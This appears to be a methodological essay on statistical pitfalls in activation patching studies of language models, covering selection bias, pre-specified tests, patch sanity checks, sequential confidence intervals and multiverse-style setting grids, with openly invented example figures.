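| The behaviour is localised here | Results for several values of K, for both directions of copying and for each prompt template | Denoising the set restores most of the behaviour and noising it removes most of it, while equally small sets elsewhere do neither |
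| The model ordinarily uses this mechanism | The channels' natural range of values, their activity on unpatched prompts, and every step that the study assumed instead of testing | Patched states close to natural ones, and correct advance predictions of what happens on new prompts when particular steps fail |

The sign of an effect depends on the size of the intervention and the direction of patching, as well as on which channels are patched. "Head 9.6 helps" is therefore an incomplete claim, since it is true of GPT-2 small only under denoising. A study must also report the replacement value, because it determines the size of the intervention.

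Claims about mechanisms usually rest on a chain of steps, and few studies test every one. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose reporting this in a "licensing statement", which names the property claimed and the evidence examined, then marks each step as supported, unsupported or assumed. The evidence licenses a conclusion if it supports every step. If some steps are only assumed, the licence is conditional, and if any step is unsupported, the evidence does not license the conclusion.

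The format was designed for claims about monitoring a model's written reasoning, but it also suits patching. For example, a study might have tested whether a head affects the answer but only assumed that the effect passes through a particular later head.

### Selection makes effects look larger

Suppose a researcher patches 100 channels one at a time on 100 prompts. Every channel has the same true average effect on the logit difference, +0.10, and each effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. Each measured average then has a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 standard errors too high:

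0.10 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.35

An ordinary 95% interval around this estimate runs from about 0.15 to 0.55 and misses the true value of 0.10. On 100 new prompts, the same channel's measured effect will be 0.10 on average, because the luck that ranked it first does not carry over. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Choosing channels by their measured effects also inflates the estimated total for a set of channels. The ten highest-scoring channels have an average score of about 0.27, so their measured effects add up to about 2.7, although their true effects add up to only 1.0. If the channels don't interact, patching all ten on new prompts will change the logit difference by about 1.0. A researcher who compared this with the original 2.7 might wrongly conclude that the channels interfere with one another. Measuring each channel's effect again on the new prompts would prevent this mistake.

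In real networks the true effects differ, so the top channel usually is better than average, though by less than it seems. If the true effects and the errors are both normally distributed:

expected true effect = average + (measured effect − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is the standard error. When the two are equal, half of the channel's apparent lead over the average disappears on new prompts.

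*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this shrinkage in a different setting. A language model proposed several rewrites, and an automated loop kept the one that scored best on 8 to 256 test items. On held-out items, the chosen rewrite's advantage shrank by about as much as a noise model of this kind implied.

### A scan that did not hold up

Patching experiments by Li and colleagues show why a study needs to separate selection from testing. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a false hint that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. The hint sometimes made the model switch from the right answer to the wrong one. The researchers denoised the hinted runs and measured how much of the right answer's lead returned. They then compared the switched cases with matched controls in which the model had not switched.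 Patching a site specifically responsible for the switch should restore more of that lead in the switched cases than in the controls.

The researchers ran seven tests of this kind. In one, they scanned six layers and the last 24 token positions, or 144 sites, in 33 changed cases and 33 controls. They searched for sites where the two groups differed and found a positive difference, but when they patched the selected sites together, the difference was negative. They then divided the changed cases into parts, chose sites without using one part, and tested those sites on that part. The difference was again negative. None of the seven tests established greater recovery in the changed cases.

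Every choice has to be made without the test cases. In another of the seven tests, the researchers chose candidate layers this way but still picked the best layer and position within each test case, which reintroduced some of the selection bias. Even the held-out test was not fully separated, because one control appeared in more than one part of the data.

Selection bias could explain why only the scan was positive, but the negative results are harder to interpret. The score is normalised recovery, clipped between 0 and 1, so if the hint had little effect in a control case, even a small change could produce a score of 1. Li and colleagues therefore conclude only that their methods did not isolate a compact mechanism in the changed cases, not that the mechanism is weaker there.

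### Fixing the choices in advance

Held-out prompts offer little protection if the researcher keeps adjusting the analysis after seeing the results. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) fixed 36 candidate effects, the controls and the success criteria before opening the confirmation data.

The experiment tested whether an operation, such as stepping forwards or backwards, transfers between numbers and letters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For a number such as 3, Shan subtracted the activation for "next" from the activation for "previous", and added this difference while the model computed the letter after "i". If the operation transfers, the model's output should shift from "j" towards "h".

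The controls were 32 random directions and a difference taken from the wrong operation. Each matched the real patch's displacement norm to the last bit of a 16-bit number. This precision is hardly necessary statistically, but it leaves researchers no tolerance to adjust. Shan also ran four kinds of patch that should do nothing, and all 1,344 of these had an effect of exactly zero.

In the first round, 12 of the 36 candidates were eligible, mainly because the model answered accurately enough without a patch. Five of those 12 passed. In the confirmation round, six candidates were eligible and three passed. Only one candidate passed both rounds. Of the other four that passed the first round, two failed the confirmation test and two were no longer eligible for it.

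A candidate had to succeed on all 12 measures to pass, so Shan used the largest of its 12 p-values. For the successful candidate this was 0.0002, or 0.007 after correction for the 36 candidates. The patch recovered 55% of the difference between the two answers, while the wrong operation recovered about 29%, so roughly half of the recovery was specific to the operation. The evidence comes from one candidate in one model. Shan also kept the advance plan in a private record, which outsiders can't check as they could a public registration.

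Researchers can also report a failed test and learn from it. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rewritten questions that cause a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Their first test of patching individual components showed no clear benefit across all cases. They reported this, explored the failures, and settled on a revised rule before testing 250 new questions. The revised patch changed one attention block in Qwen3-32B and corrected 13 of 27 failures, while 108 matched random patches corrected none.

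A separate experiment did not meet the criterion set in advance, a positive average effect. A later analysis, reported as post hoc, correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 73 of 82 cases.

### Checking that the patch works

Patching a run with its own values should change nothing, and patching in all the values from the clean run should restore the clean result. If either check fails, something is wrong with the procedure, whatever effects single components seem to have.

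*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's patching results as confirmed only if full restoration corrects at least 80% of the model's failures. These failures are on questions the model answered correctly until the researchers added typos or similar errors. Full restoration replaces the activations in every layer with those from the clean question. The paper calls this an identity patch, a name Shan uses for one of the patches that should do nothing.

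| Model | Failures corrected by the all-layer patch |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% |

If the patch had replaced every activation at every position, all the models would have given their clean answers, so the patch must have missed something in the models that failed. One possible cause is that typos change how a text splits into tokens, so the positions in the two runs may not line up.

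The requirement also affected the paper's conclusion. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, patching tended to help least in the layers that the errors had changed most, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. In Gemma-2-9B the correlation was +0.39, but Labiosa and colleagues excluded this result because the model did not meet the requirement. They also excluded Mistral, whose correlation agreed with their conclusion. These exclusions are reasonable if they fixed the threshold before seeing the correlations, since a researcher could otherwise choose a threshold that removes an inconvenient result.

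A study should report the floor, meaning the share of failures that meaningless patches correct, as well as the ceiling. If the floor is high, a high ceiling is not enough to support a causal claim. In Qwen2.5-14B, a random patch corrected 20.5% of failures.

### Intervals for results that researchers monitor

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher chose the number of prompts beforehand. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop once the results look clear, which makes a false positive more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

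Each interval covers the average of a score between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For patching, the score is normalised recovery, clipped at 0 and 1. With a fixed number of prompts n, a 95% interval can extend this far on either side of the measured average:

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

For 2,000 prompts, the margin is 0.030. To allow for stopping at any time, Asiaee spreads the 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin to 0.070.

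A more efficient method, based on betting, reduced the margin to about 0.005 in tests on IOI. It places a series of imaginary bets against each possible value of the average. Bets against a wrong value tend to make money, and the interval excludes a value once the capital from betting against it has grown twentyfold. For a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small, this method needed 102 patched runs to certify a recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

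Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem to cause failures. A plain average would then give those interventions too much influence, so Asiaee weights the results. If an intervention should make up 1% of the tests but the researcher runs it 16% of the time, each of its results gets a weight of 1/16. The researcher may use all earlier results to choose the next test but must choose it before seeing its score. The sampler must keep drawing from the original distribution part of the time so that no result gets a very large weight.

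The basic guarantee covers one effect chosen in advance. For a scan of 144 heads, a researcher can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the heads, so that all 144 intervals contain their true values with at least 95% probability. With 2,000 prompts, this widens the fixed-sample margin from 0.030 to 0.047. In the example with 100 channels, a similar correction would give the top channel an interval from about 0 to 0.70, which contains the true value of 0.10. But the estimate would still be 0.35, so a test on new prompts gives a better idea of the effect's size.

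The guarantees assume that the inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution. If all the prompts come from a few templates, the interval does not cover other templates. The interval also does not cover other interventions. In one of Asiaee's tests, a compressed image classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when the intervention swapped about a tenth of the hidden values, but only 56% when it swapped about half.

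Clipped scores also can't support a claim about the sign of an effect. Recoveries of −0.4 and +0.4 average to zero, but clipping changes the −0.4 to 0, which raises the average to 0.2. A set with no average effect can therefore have a certified positive score. Asiaee notes that other versions of the intervals can handle unbounded measures, such as the raw logit difference, under additional assumptions.

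A patching score can have a narrow interval without being evidence of a mechanism. Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 0.95 for just three name mover heads. Like other denoising results, this supports the claim that restoring these heads' outputs nearly restores the answer, but not that three heads perform the task. Asiaee notes more generally that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish that the quantity captures the right causal structure.

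### Reporting a grid of settings

Choosing one setting in advance prevents a researcher from picking the most favourable result, but it does not show how much the result depends on the setting. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares the possible analyses to a decision tree, in which a preregistered result is still only one leaf. Testing a grid of settings shows how the result varies between them.

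The constructed example with channels A, B and C has three ranking rules and three set sizes, so doses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give a small grid of 27 settings. Suppose the researcher had chosen exact single patches, K = 2 and a full swap in advance. The effect in that setting is −0.5.

| Dose | Positive effects | Negative effects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | +0.63 to +1.63 |
| 1 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | −1.00 to +2.00 |
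| 1.5 | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 | −7.13 to +3.00 |

The effect is positive in 13 of the 27 settings, or 48%. Excluding the settings that overshoot to 1.5, it is positive in 12 of 18, or 67%. These percentages depend on which settings the researcher chose, so neither is the probability that the effect is positive.

Some patches also appear in the grid more than once, because different ranking rules can select the same channels. Counting each distinct patch once changes the share from 48% to 56% (10 of 18). A study should therefore list its settings, report effects separately for each dose, and mark the setting chosen in advance.

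Psychologists developed similar methods for data analysis. According to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualising their results, Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 to repeat an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Specification-curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published in 2020, also identifies which choices matter most and adds a joint statistical inference across all specifications. Edward Leamer's extreme bounds analysis, published in 1983, finds the smallest and largest estimates.

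*IPMAN* distinguishes between wanting to know the estimates and wanting to know which specifications produced them, and argues that current ways of reporting serve the second purpose poorly. For patching, information about the specifications is often more useful. For example, the overall range of effects in the three-channel grid is less informative than the fact that every effect is positive at half dose.

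*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought multiverse analysis to machine learning. One of its analyses re-examined whether training on large batches makes models generalise worse, and found that the effect of batch size depended on the learning rate. Reporting only the percentage of positive results would have hidden that dependence.

A multiverse analysis in psychology usually changes how researchers process data from a finished experiment, but a patching grid can change the experiment itself. A new dose or set size is a different intervention on the network.

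### Cost and pooling

Patching across a full grid of settings may be practical, although a common objection is that it takes too much compute. Three ranking rules, four set sizes and three doses give 36 settings, and testing them on 600 prompts takes 21,600 patched runs. That is fewer runs than it takes to patch each of the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small on a single pair of prompts. Random controls take far more compute, since 199 random sets would require 119,400 runs for one setting alone. A reasonable compromise is to run the full controls only at the setting chosen in advance and to use fewer prompts for the rest of the grid.

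*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) suggests that AI agents could make multiverse analysis routine by running many versions of an analysis without a person listing each one. But different agents can favour the same choices, so their agreement doesn't show that they tried the settings most likely to change the result.

The objection that some settings correspond to different questions is harder to answer. For example, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven kinds of choice in circuit discovery on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, including the discovery method, the replacement values, the output measure and the circuit-size threshold, for a total of 15,840 settings. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers it mainly used and how many components it had.

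Only 7,561 settings produced a circuit. Two of these settings chosen at random led to different statements about the circuit 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of these settings, was that the circuit is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it has few components, mainly in late layers.

The 73.2% figure is not the chance that two researchers would disagree, because researchers don't choose their settings at random and often use the same defaults. It also depends on which settings remained. One of the four output measures was used in 52% of the remaining settings, instead of the planned 25%. Fixing the output measure reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, more than fixing any other choice did.

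Pooling circuits of different sizes reversed one comparison. In the pooled data, random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 67.7% of the time, which makes the discovered circuits look less consistent than chance. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. The pooled figure is misleading because any random circuit with at least 1,000 edges touches every component, so all of these circuits produce the same statement. Mahale also reports no p-values across settings, because the settings are parts of a design and not independent observations.

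Researchers can meet this objection by first deciding what the claim is about. If it is about a particular set of channels, they should keep that set fixed while varying the prompts, output measure and replacement values. If the claim is that a small set can restore the behaviour, they can also vary the ranking rule and K. In either case, they should summarise noising effects separately from denoising effects, and partial swaps separately from overshoots.

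### A model results paragraph

Every number in this example is invented.

> Attribution patching on 400 prompts selected 20 MLP neurons, read after the activation function. The preregistered plan was to noise these neurons at the final token, fully swapping in values from the paired prompt (t = 1), and measure the logit difference. On 600 prompts from new templates, this patch lowered the logit difference from 3.20 by 0.84 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.96), compared with 1.12 on the selection prompts. Denoising the same neurons raised it by 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40). The median displacement norm was 6.1. None of 199 random sets of 20 neurons from the same layers lowered the logit difference by more than 0.29 (p = 0.005). None of 199 activation differences between unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same norm and added at the same place, lowered it by more than 0.66 (p = 0.005). Patching runs with their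 own values changed nothing, and restoring every layer recovered the full clean logit difference. Across three ranking rules, four set sizes (K = 5 to 40) and doses of 0.5 and 1, noising lowered the logit difference in all 24 settings, by 0.11 to 1.31. At a dose of 2, noising lowered it in 7 of 12 settings, and the effects ranged from a fall of 1.90 to a rise of 0.40. These results support the claim that the 20 neurons matter more than others for this task. They do not show that the behaviour is localised there, because 74% of the logit difference remains after noising.
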